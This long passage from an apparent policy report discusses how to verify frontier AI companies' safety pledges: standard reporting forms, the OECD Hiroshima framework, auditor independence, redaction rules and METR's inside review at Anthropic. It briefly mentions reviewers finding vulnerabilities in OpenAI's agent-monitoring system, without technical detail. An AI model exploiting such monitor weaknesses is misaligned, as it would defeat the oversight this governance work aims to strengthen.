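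A more worrying possibility is that companies will sign precise but undemanding pledges, as the participants in the Singapore experiment did. Reporting separately how demanding each pledge is would at least expose this. Drafters can also split the text. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the finer details into appendices to keep the main document readable. A government could go further by letting companies sign the general text with or without the checkable appendix, and publishing a list of signatories for each version. Customers and journalists could then ask why a company had signed only the general text.

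Another objection is that precise wording invites companies to comply with the letter of a pledge and ignore its purpose. The company in the trust and safety example could appoint a head who approves everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published frameworks, acknowledges a similar weakness in its criteria. A company could score well by setting thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or by promising an audit and then choosing a weak auditor.

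Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it, because the pledge was too vague to give them a basis for weighing the two.

With a precise pledge, reviewers can at least see the evasion and close the gap in the next version. If the head of trust and safety approves 40 releases in a row and never asks for a change, reviewers can see that in the records. The drafters can also state the purpose of each promise next to its wording, so that a reviewer can report that a company kept the promise but defeated its purpose. Reviewers should keep that comment separate from the mark, or raters will again agree less often.

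Some promises are probably better left vague. A spending target for "advancing AI safety research" would be easy to check, but companies could meet it by relabelling existing work. The drafters can keep vague promises as statements of aims, as long as the review body announces before the first round that it will not score them.

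## Setting a standard report

Suppose two companies promise to measure how easily attackers can get their models to help with a cyberattack. One reports that 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and the other reports that 87 per cent of attackers succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The two models could be equally safe, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of working, has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

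To compare two companies, or one company in two different years, a reviewer needs reports that share these features:

- The same questions, with a short list of permitted answers.
- The same units, such as successes per attempt.
- The exact model versions that the company tested, and the version it released.
- The method, including how long the testers had and whether the model's safeguards were switched on.
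- Null and negative results, meaning tests that found nothing and tests that went badly.
- Changes since the last report. A company that replaces a test should run the old and new tests once on the same model, or readers can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test.
- The signature of a named officer who answers for the contents.

The OECD runs the main attempt at a common report for AI developers. It has fixed questions but few of the other features.

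### The Hiroshima reporting framework

After a pilot in summer 2024, the OECD opened its reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct in February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the original 39 questions, in seven sections covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Most called for free-text answers, and companies decided how much to write.

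*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) assessed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. The reports described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. The researchers partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?"

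On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0, which combines tick-boxes with free text. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler for small firms. It separates organisations that train models from those that build applications on them or only use them, and adds questions about AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Another question covers how a company defines the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, which overlaps with the Seoul commitments.

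Tick-boxes make answers easier to count but not necessarily easier to compare. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the questions on risk, security and transparency do not require companies to list the model versions their answers cover. One question concerns what a company publishes about "any of your AI products". A company that published test results for one of its ten products can therefore tick the same box as a company that published them for all ten.

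The OECD also wants a wide range of organisations to take part, and those that have reported include a French public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. Organisers can't reasonably require attack success rates on a form that also has to suit a school, so a stocktake of the leading developers needs its own questions.

### Who reports and who checks

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from the first round and 35 dated 2026. The guide *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), lists nine Japanese and seven American organisations among the first 25.

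| Developer | First round | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Promised, not yet published |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral | No report | Promised, not yet published |
| Meta, Nvidia, xAI | No report | No report |

Meta, Nvidia and xAI make up half of the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised a version 2.0 report, but a comparison of the OECD's lists suggests that only about 20 of them had published one six months later. No Chinese developer has reported. The framework is open only to organisations in OECD countries, Global Partnership on AI member countries, or places that have signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

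Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations must attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The 2025 form had a tick box for this but no space for a name.

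The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or for acting inconsistently with its report. But the secretariat doesn't check for either, so someone outside it would have to find the problem first. The OECD may also remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so by the end of November 2026 Amazon was a month late.

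### What a checkable answer looks like

OpenAI's first submission, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), contains both an uncheckable claim and a checkable one in its answer to the same question about testing. OpenAI wrote that it "employs rigorous red-teaming processes". No evidence could refute this, because OpenAI did not define "rigorous". Two paragraphs later, it wrote that "more than 100 external red teamers", who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. A reviewer with the contracts could count the people and would find the claim false if there were only 60.

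The second answer is much better, but it still omits how many hours these people worked, what they tried and how often they succeeded. Even a true, checkable claim may not help anyone judge how safe the model is.

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's answer without inside access. Anthropic wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that "We publish model/system cards or addendums with each model release". An outsider could disprove this by finding one release that had neither.

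Most of Anthropic's other answers, however, simply direct readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. Anthropic updated the executive summary there in July 2026, so readers who follow the links from the April 2025 report may not find what the company was reporting at the time. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if this means copying text from elsewhere. A review body should require this, or at least keep a dated copy of every linked page.

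### What companies already publish

The leading developers already publish three kinds of document that a standard report could draw on. A safety framework sets out what a company plans to do. A system card describes one model and its test results, and usually comes out with the model. A risk report gives the company's overall judgement of how much danger its models pose, including models it uses only internally. A stocktake needs all three, because a plan is no evidence that the company followed it, and test results mean little without the thresholds the company promised to apply.

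Companies' frameworks vary in what they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update the policy. Nine cover when or how often to run tests. Only seven cover elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that tests don't underestimate them. Without adequate elicitation, a company could run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous ability.

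System cards can also look complete but be uninformative. In its card for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI described the training data as "diverse datasets", including public information, data from partners and material from users, which nearly any developer could have written. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave this description a 0 for explaining how the company acquired the data.

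The law now requires some reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and most of them use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The required contents overlap considerably with the Hiroshima questions.

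| Content | Hiroshima version 2.0 | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | Description of how the company sets them | Part of the published framework | Measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| Security of model weights | Tick-boxes and free text | Part of the published framework | Part of the framework |
| Test results for a named model | Not required | Summary published with each new model | Report to the EU's AI Office |
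| Serious incidents | Description of procedures | Reports to the state | Reports to the AI Office, with deadlines |
| Main readers | Public | Public | Officials, with a public summary |

The EU code has the most exact timetable for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out its deadlines: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A stocktake could use the same deadlines.

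Companies have already begun to combine these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under the California law and its public summary for the EU code, and it overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework. This seems sensible. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, complained at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that each set of voluntary commitments added "yet another complexity". A review body could accept text a company has already filed elsewhere if the company places it under the right question and adds whatever is missing. For most developers, the missing parts would probably be fixed units, dropped tests and changes since last time.

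### How a true report can mislead

A company can give a false impression using only true statements, and four ways of doing so are especially relevant to AI.

A company that picks its own tests can pick ones its model will pass, or leave out the risks that worry reviewers most. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks. According to METR, its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Most other frameworks also cover biological weapons. Cohere was open about this. Sara Hooker, then its vice president of research, told the Paris summit that others focused more on "sci fi, long-term risks". But a reader told only that Cohere and Google had both assessed their models would assume the assessments covered similar dangers.

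**Choice of model version.** In April 2025, Meta advertised a very high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta had earned that ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Meta had disclosed the difference in small print. The same thing could happen in a safety report if a company tested a cautious version and released one that refuses fewer requests.

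Reports of successful attacks are hard to interpret if they leave out the number of attempts. "Our testers found 12 ways to break the safeguards" could describe 12 successes in 50 attempts or 12 in 50,000. The number of attempts also matters when none succeeds. If testers make N independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is 10 per cent for 30 failed attempts and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. Real attackers may be more skilled than the testers, which would make these limits too low.

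Companies can also leave out the number of versions they tested. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh found that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above their true score. A company that tests several versions for safety and publishes only the best result benefits from the same effect, whether it means to or not.

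Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. For three weeks, people used the model without the information meant to help them judge it. A yearly review that recorded only whether a card existed would miss this delay, so the form should record the dates of the model's release and the card's publication.

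Hedged wording causes a related problem. Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface told the Paris summit that companies' safety documents contained a lot of language such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. A company cannot break a promise worded like that. Replacing free text with a date, a number or a yes-or-no answer removes most of this hedging, but companies should still have space to explain unusual cases.

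### Handling confidential information

The OECD publishes every Hiroshima answer in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential information. This avoids leaks, but it also keeps the most useful evidence, such as access logs and detailed test results, out of the system. Participants in the 2024 pilot had worried about how the OECD would use and share sensitive answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*.

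Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A full account of how testers got a model to explain a dangerous experiment would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. But companies can also claim confidentiality to avoid awkward questions. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies to describe their safety teams and give the number of technical staff, one replied that this was "company confidential". Other companies disclose such figures, so it is hard to see what harm a rough number would do.

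A review body has three tools, and it probably needs all of them:

1. A public summary that answers every question, if only with a code or a range. "Between 1,000 and 5,000 attempts" reveals little to an attacker.
2. A full version for the reviewers, who can use it to reach a finding but cannot publish it.
3. A public list of what the company withheld, with the reason for each item and the names of any outside bodies that have seen it.

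The list of withheld items takes little work to produce and does the most to discourage excessive secrecy, since a company that withholds 40 items when its rivals withhold five would be pressed to explain why. California already applies a version of this idea. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

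The list itself can reveal sensitive information. An entry reading "unrepaired flaw in the system that stores model weights", for example, would show thieves where to look. The company should be able to use a broad label instead, such as "security, weights", and give the reviewers the detail. Each entry also needs an expiry date. Information about an unreleased model usually stops being sensitive once the model is on sale, and the company should then publish it or give a new reason for withholding it.

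### A sample form for testing before release

The form below covers one pledge: "The company will test every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release." A company would complete it for each model. The question about outside testers is adapted from one in Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of developers.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model | Name and version number of the model released, and of every version tested |
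| 2. Dates | First test, last test, first use inside the company, public release, publication of the system card |
| 3. Results for each risk named in the pledge | Test used, number of attempts, number of successes, company's threshold |
| 4. Conditions | Hours of testing; safeguards on or off; tools the model could use |
| 5. Outside testers | Did an organisation with no financial or governance ties to the company test this model before release? If yes: name, dates, versions tested, freedom to publish |
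| 6. Tests not reported above | Every test that the company planned, started or dropped, with the reason |
| 7. Changes since the last form | Tests added, removed or altered; old and new results on the same model |
| 8. Withheld | Line number, reason, who has seen it, expiry date |
| 9. Decision | Who approved the release, and on what date |
| 10. Signature | Name, post and date, under the words "These answers are complete and correct to the best of my knowledge" |

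A company would have to fill in every line. Where it has no figure, it would enter a code: "none found" if it ran the test and found nothing, "not done" if it never ran the test, "withheld" if it is not disclosing the answer, and "not applicable", with a reason. Countries use similar codes in the Paris emissions tables. The first two cases look alike in an ordinary report, where a company can write that it has "no evidence" of a danger it never tested for.

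A reviewer can reach some findings without secret information. If the last test on line 2 came after the public release, the company did not finish testing in time, and the reviewer can start with that question. If none of the tested versions on line 1 matches the released one, the company has to show that the difference didn't matter. Other lines are useful mainly because a named person has signed them. An outsider can't discover a dropped test that a company leaves off line 6, but an executive who signs a false list takes a personal risk and so has a reason to check with colleagues first.

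The form would take longer to fill in than the three to four hours that the OECD estimates for its own in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, especially the first time. But a developer that has really tested its model should already have nearly all of the entries on file, and one that has to reconstruct the number of attempts months later probably didn't keep proper records. Line 3 will be the harder problem, because models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy within a year. The review body will have to replace some tests each round while keeping results comparable from year to year.

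## Choosing reviewers and giving them access to evidence

A company can complete and sign a standard form and still be wrong, so someone outside the company has to compare its answers with the evidence. Possible reviewers differ in how well they understand the technology, how independent they are of the company, how much evidence they can see and how much they may publish.

| Reviewer | Skill | Independence | Access to evidence | Freedom to publish |
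|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Very high | Poor, because they compete and may trade favours | Little, since the evidence is valuable to them | Secrecy and antitrust law limit it |
| Hired auditors | Good on security and records, uneven on AI | Poor if the company picks and pays them | Deep, if the contract allows it | The contract decides |
| Government institutes | Good where they can keep specialists | Free of the company, but not of politics | Deep, if the company agrees | The government decides |
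| Non-profit evaluators | High, but with few staff | No fees, but other ties | Deep at a few companies, which can end it | Partial |
| Journalists and campaigners | Varies | High, though campaigners have causes | Public documents and leaks | Almost complete |

Reviewers with more access to a company can usually publish less about it. The Midas Project can write freely about OpenAI but has to rely mostly on published documents. Britain's AI Safety Institute knew which companies had given it access to their models in 2024, but the public learned this from Politico. A review body needs reviewers who can see a company's internal evidence and still report candidly on it.

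Skilled people are also scarce. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), while Anthropic employs thousands. Money may be the smaller problem, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

A company's own audit team has fewer problems with access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports directly to the board and can see nearly everything. They favour having an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists, only some of whom can see the most sensitive material. Such a team can't replace an outside reviewer, because its members depend on the company for their careers. But it can keep the records in order, and an outsider can then re-check a sample of its work. The White House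 accord of 2026 calls for both internal audits and outside reviews.

### Rivals and antitrust law

OECD peer review depends on members seeing one another's evidence, which is legally risky for companies that compete. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

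American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court would first ask whether there was an agreement. Similar public statements by companies don't prove one by themselves. A joint review would give plaintiffs more evidence, because the companies would make actual agreements and meet privately. The riskiest topics would be launch dates, computing budgets and unreleased models, along with any joint decision that one company should hold a model back. To a customer, that decision could look like competitors agreeing to restrict supply, even if their reason was safety.

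The companies disagree about how much antitrust risk matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify what the government is likely to prosecute, but customers could still sue and, if they won, recover three times their losses.

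In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is hard socially as well as legally, and that past attempts at private exchange between companies ran into great difficulty.

Rivals can test each other's products with less risk. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But testing a model does not show whether its developer limits access to the weights or follows its own approval rules.

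For those questions, it seems safer for one outside reviewer to visit each company separately. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The reviewer must take care not to pass one company's secrets to another. If the companies later debate the findings, they should not discuss future products, and each should decide alone how to respond.

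### How much the reviewer takes on trust

Two reviewers can both report that a company met a pledge after doing very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reviewer verified and how much it took on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion covers | Status in January 2026 |
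|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company supplies | Mainly one system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public evidence | The company as well as its systems | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
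| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a serious deception | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

The top level is so hard to reach because it requires proof that no undisclosed evidence exists. An auditor can check the test logs that a company hands over, but has no reliable way yet to prove that the company isn't withholding logs from another model. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to close that gap.

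Several people who worked on the proposal belong to METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could get work from a larger audit industry. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't make the levels less useful as labels.

A review body should probably assign a level to each finding instead of one level to the whole review. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A single level for the whole review would hide the difference between the vulnerabilities, which the reviewers saw for themselves, and the repairs, which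 rest on OpenAI's word.

Findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues judge that reviews of a model's behaviour lose their value fastest, because people keep inventing new ways around its safeguards, while reviews of who may approve a release last longest. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards should name the version tested and lapse when the company changes it.

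### Who picks and pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Auditors disclose every financial relationship with the companies they audit.
- All audits use standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, wait for a set period first.
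- A separate body checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies.

They also want experts to explore, urgently, ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

The best evidence for changing who pays reviewers comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required certain plants to have a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

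In one study, researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system. The system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors on the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Plants on the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

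This evidence is unusually good because the plants were chosen at random, which makes it unlikely that something else explains the difference. But the researchers changed several things together, so we don't know how much randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally or re-checking their work would have achieved alone. Plants also had a reason to clean up once the readings became accurate, because the regulator could punish them severely, even by closing them. A voluntary AI stocktake has no comparable power over the companies it reviews.

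The measurements were also simpler. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number. Some AI claims, such as the success rate of an attack on a particular version of a model, can also be checked by repeating the measurement. But two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a company's overall risk is low.

A review body could still copy the main features. Companies would pay into a common fund according to their size. The review body would keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each company, and pay a fixed fee. A second auditor would repeat part of the work. Companies will object to letting in an auditor they did not choose, so each might be allowed to refuse one because of a documented conflict of interest. The list would be short at first. With three auditors and six companies, each auditor would review the same companies again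 within a few rounds, so the second auditor's checks would matter more than the random selection.

Refusing fees altogether is another answer, and METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. Gyges argues that this doesn't make it independent of Anthropic:

- METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which has a large cash value.
- METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.
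- It received $10 million through a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes.

Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't check Anthropic in any meaningful way. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written this. But Gyges is right about revocable access, and METR has acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

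### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the most detailed public example of a reviewer with inside access. The terms changed from one review to the next.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | How well the Claude Mythos 5.1 model could do AI research | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | It could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text |
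| 20 October | The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | It could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
| 5 November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

The first row comes from METR (2026). The second comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, who called their review relatively lightweight and expected better terms in future. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment in September. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access" and named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy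 Accenture as other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and workspace.

The November work began with a claim in the August risk report. Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and the published report described the gain in research speed as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

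In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers could not have learned this from the public report. The public statement may have been accurate, in which case a reviewer who checked only whether it was true would have passed it. A reviewer who gets both the public and non-public versions of a report can list every important difference between them. This takes little work and should be a standard step.

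METR also made its own estimate, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI inside the company. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

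The published part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. This composite rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Bot Mutiny).

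In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including measures of progress in algorithms, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public therefore can't check much of the analysis behind this worrying conclusion.

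Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is better than most, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more for any given passage.

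METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. It also disclosed that, before it had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

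The assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because METR interviewed staff and examined Anthropic's research as a whole. But it still relied on records that the company had selected or agreed to supply, and it addressed only one of the many questions a full audit would cover.

### Rules for access and redaction

Since a company can change its mind halfway through a review, the terms belong in the pledge or in a standard contract that every signatory accepts. They should at least cover:

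1. The records that the reviewer can see, including private versions of public reports.
2. The right to interview staff without their managers present.
3. A public list of every request that the company refused or cut short.
4. A ban on editing or vetoing conclusions. The company may correct factual errors and ask for redactions.
5. The reviewer's right to disclose how far each conclusion depends on redacted evidence.
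6. A neutral person, acceptable to both sides, who rules on disputed redactions.

METR's November terms already included the fifth item. The main item missing was the sixth, because Anthropic alone decided what to remove. A retired judge with a technical adviser could do the job, but finding people whom every company trusts with its secrets will take time.

Companies can also reduce the risk of leaks without refusing access. Gomez and colleagues suggest access that expires after a set time and "clean rooms" where auditors can examine sensitive files but can't take copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

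When the public gets a redacted report, someone with authority should still get the full one. Brundage and colleagues propose sending it to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that this required redactions, but backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

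### The government route

Governments have advantages as reviewers that non-profits can't match. They know more about real attackers, they can protect secrets under criminal law, and companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with them. The American testing framework of 2026 offers these advantages, but almost nothing is published under it.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to design a process for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The government had still not published the resulting voluntary framework in September. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that officials had no duty to disclose how they assess a model. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,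 the government's main AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

While officials worked on the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group two weeks before its wider release. About 100 organisations had early access, but the government did not publish how it chose them. De Mooy accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable, but she objects that outsiders cannot tell which models the rules cover, when the 30 days begin, or how a developer can challenge a decision.

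METR's readers at least know its conclusions, how uncertain it was and how much evidence is missing. The US process may give outsiders only a company's statement that its model completed the review. A stocktake could not treat that statement as evidence of safety, because outsiders don't know what a model has to do to complete the review. The stocktake should mark the safety claim "not shown", even if the tests were excellent.

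Officials could publish much more without helping attackers. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. She asks for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the officials decided. For a stocktake, the most useful addition would be a short public notice for each model giving its version, the dates of the review and the outcome. A reviewer could then check whether a company kept its promise to submit its models before release, even if the test results stayed secret.

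### How many claims to check

No reviewer has time to check everything, but a random sample can catch a good deal. Suppose that a company's report contains 40 claims, that 4 of them are false, and that the reviewer checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false claim is:

P = 1 − C(36, *n*) ÷ C(40, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only true claims. For 10 checks, the formula reduces to 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 70 per cent, because the reviewer misses every false claim only if all four are among the 30 left unchecked. For 20 checks, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 95 per cent.

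The result depends heavily on how many false claims there are.

| Claims checked, out of 40 | 1 false claim | 2 false claims | 4 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a careless company but poor at catching one that lies once about something important. The reviewer should check every claim that bears on a severe risk and sample only from the rest. If the sample contains a false claim, the reviewer should check all the remaining claims.

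The formula also assumes that a reviewer who checks a false claim always recognises it. If the reviewer does so only half the time, 10 checks have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four false claims, and 20 checks have a 69 per cent chance. Weak access to evidence can therefore reduce the chance of detection as much as a small sample does.

The company must not know in advance which claims the reviewer will pick, or it will prepare those and neglect the others. The review body should draw the sample after an officer has signed the report, using a published random method so that the company can't complain of bias.

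Sampling can test only claims that could turn out to be false, and Cotra doubts that companies make enough of them. She thinks their statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, no company covers all the important questions, and the science is too young for an audit to settle those questions. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators.

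This is a fair criticism of a stocktake that only checks off a company's own statements. It applies less to promises about dates, approvals and access to weights, which a reviewer can check today. A review body could reserve perhaps a quarter of each reviewer's time for questions the company did not choose. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came from that kind of work and was more informative than a verdict on the sentence in the August report would have been.

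## Scoring companies and publishing the results

A review round produces dozens of findings on each company, and few customers or ministers will read them all, so existing scorecards give each company a letter or a number. Journalists can report a score in one line, but it doesn't show the choices about weights and evidence that can change which company ranks first.

### The existing scorecards

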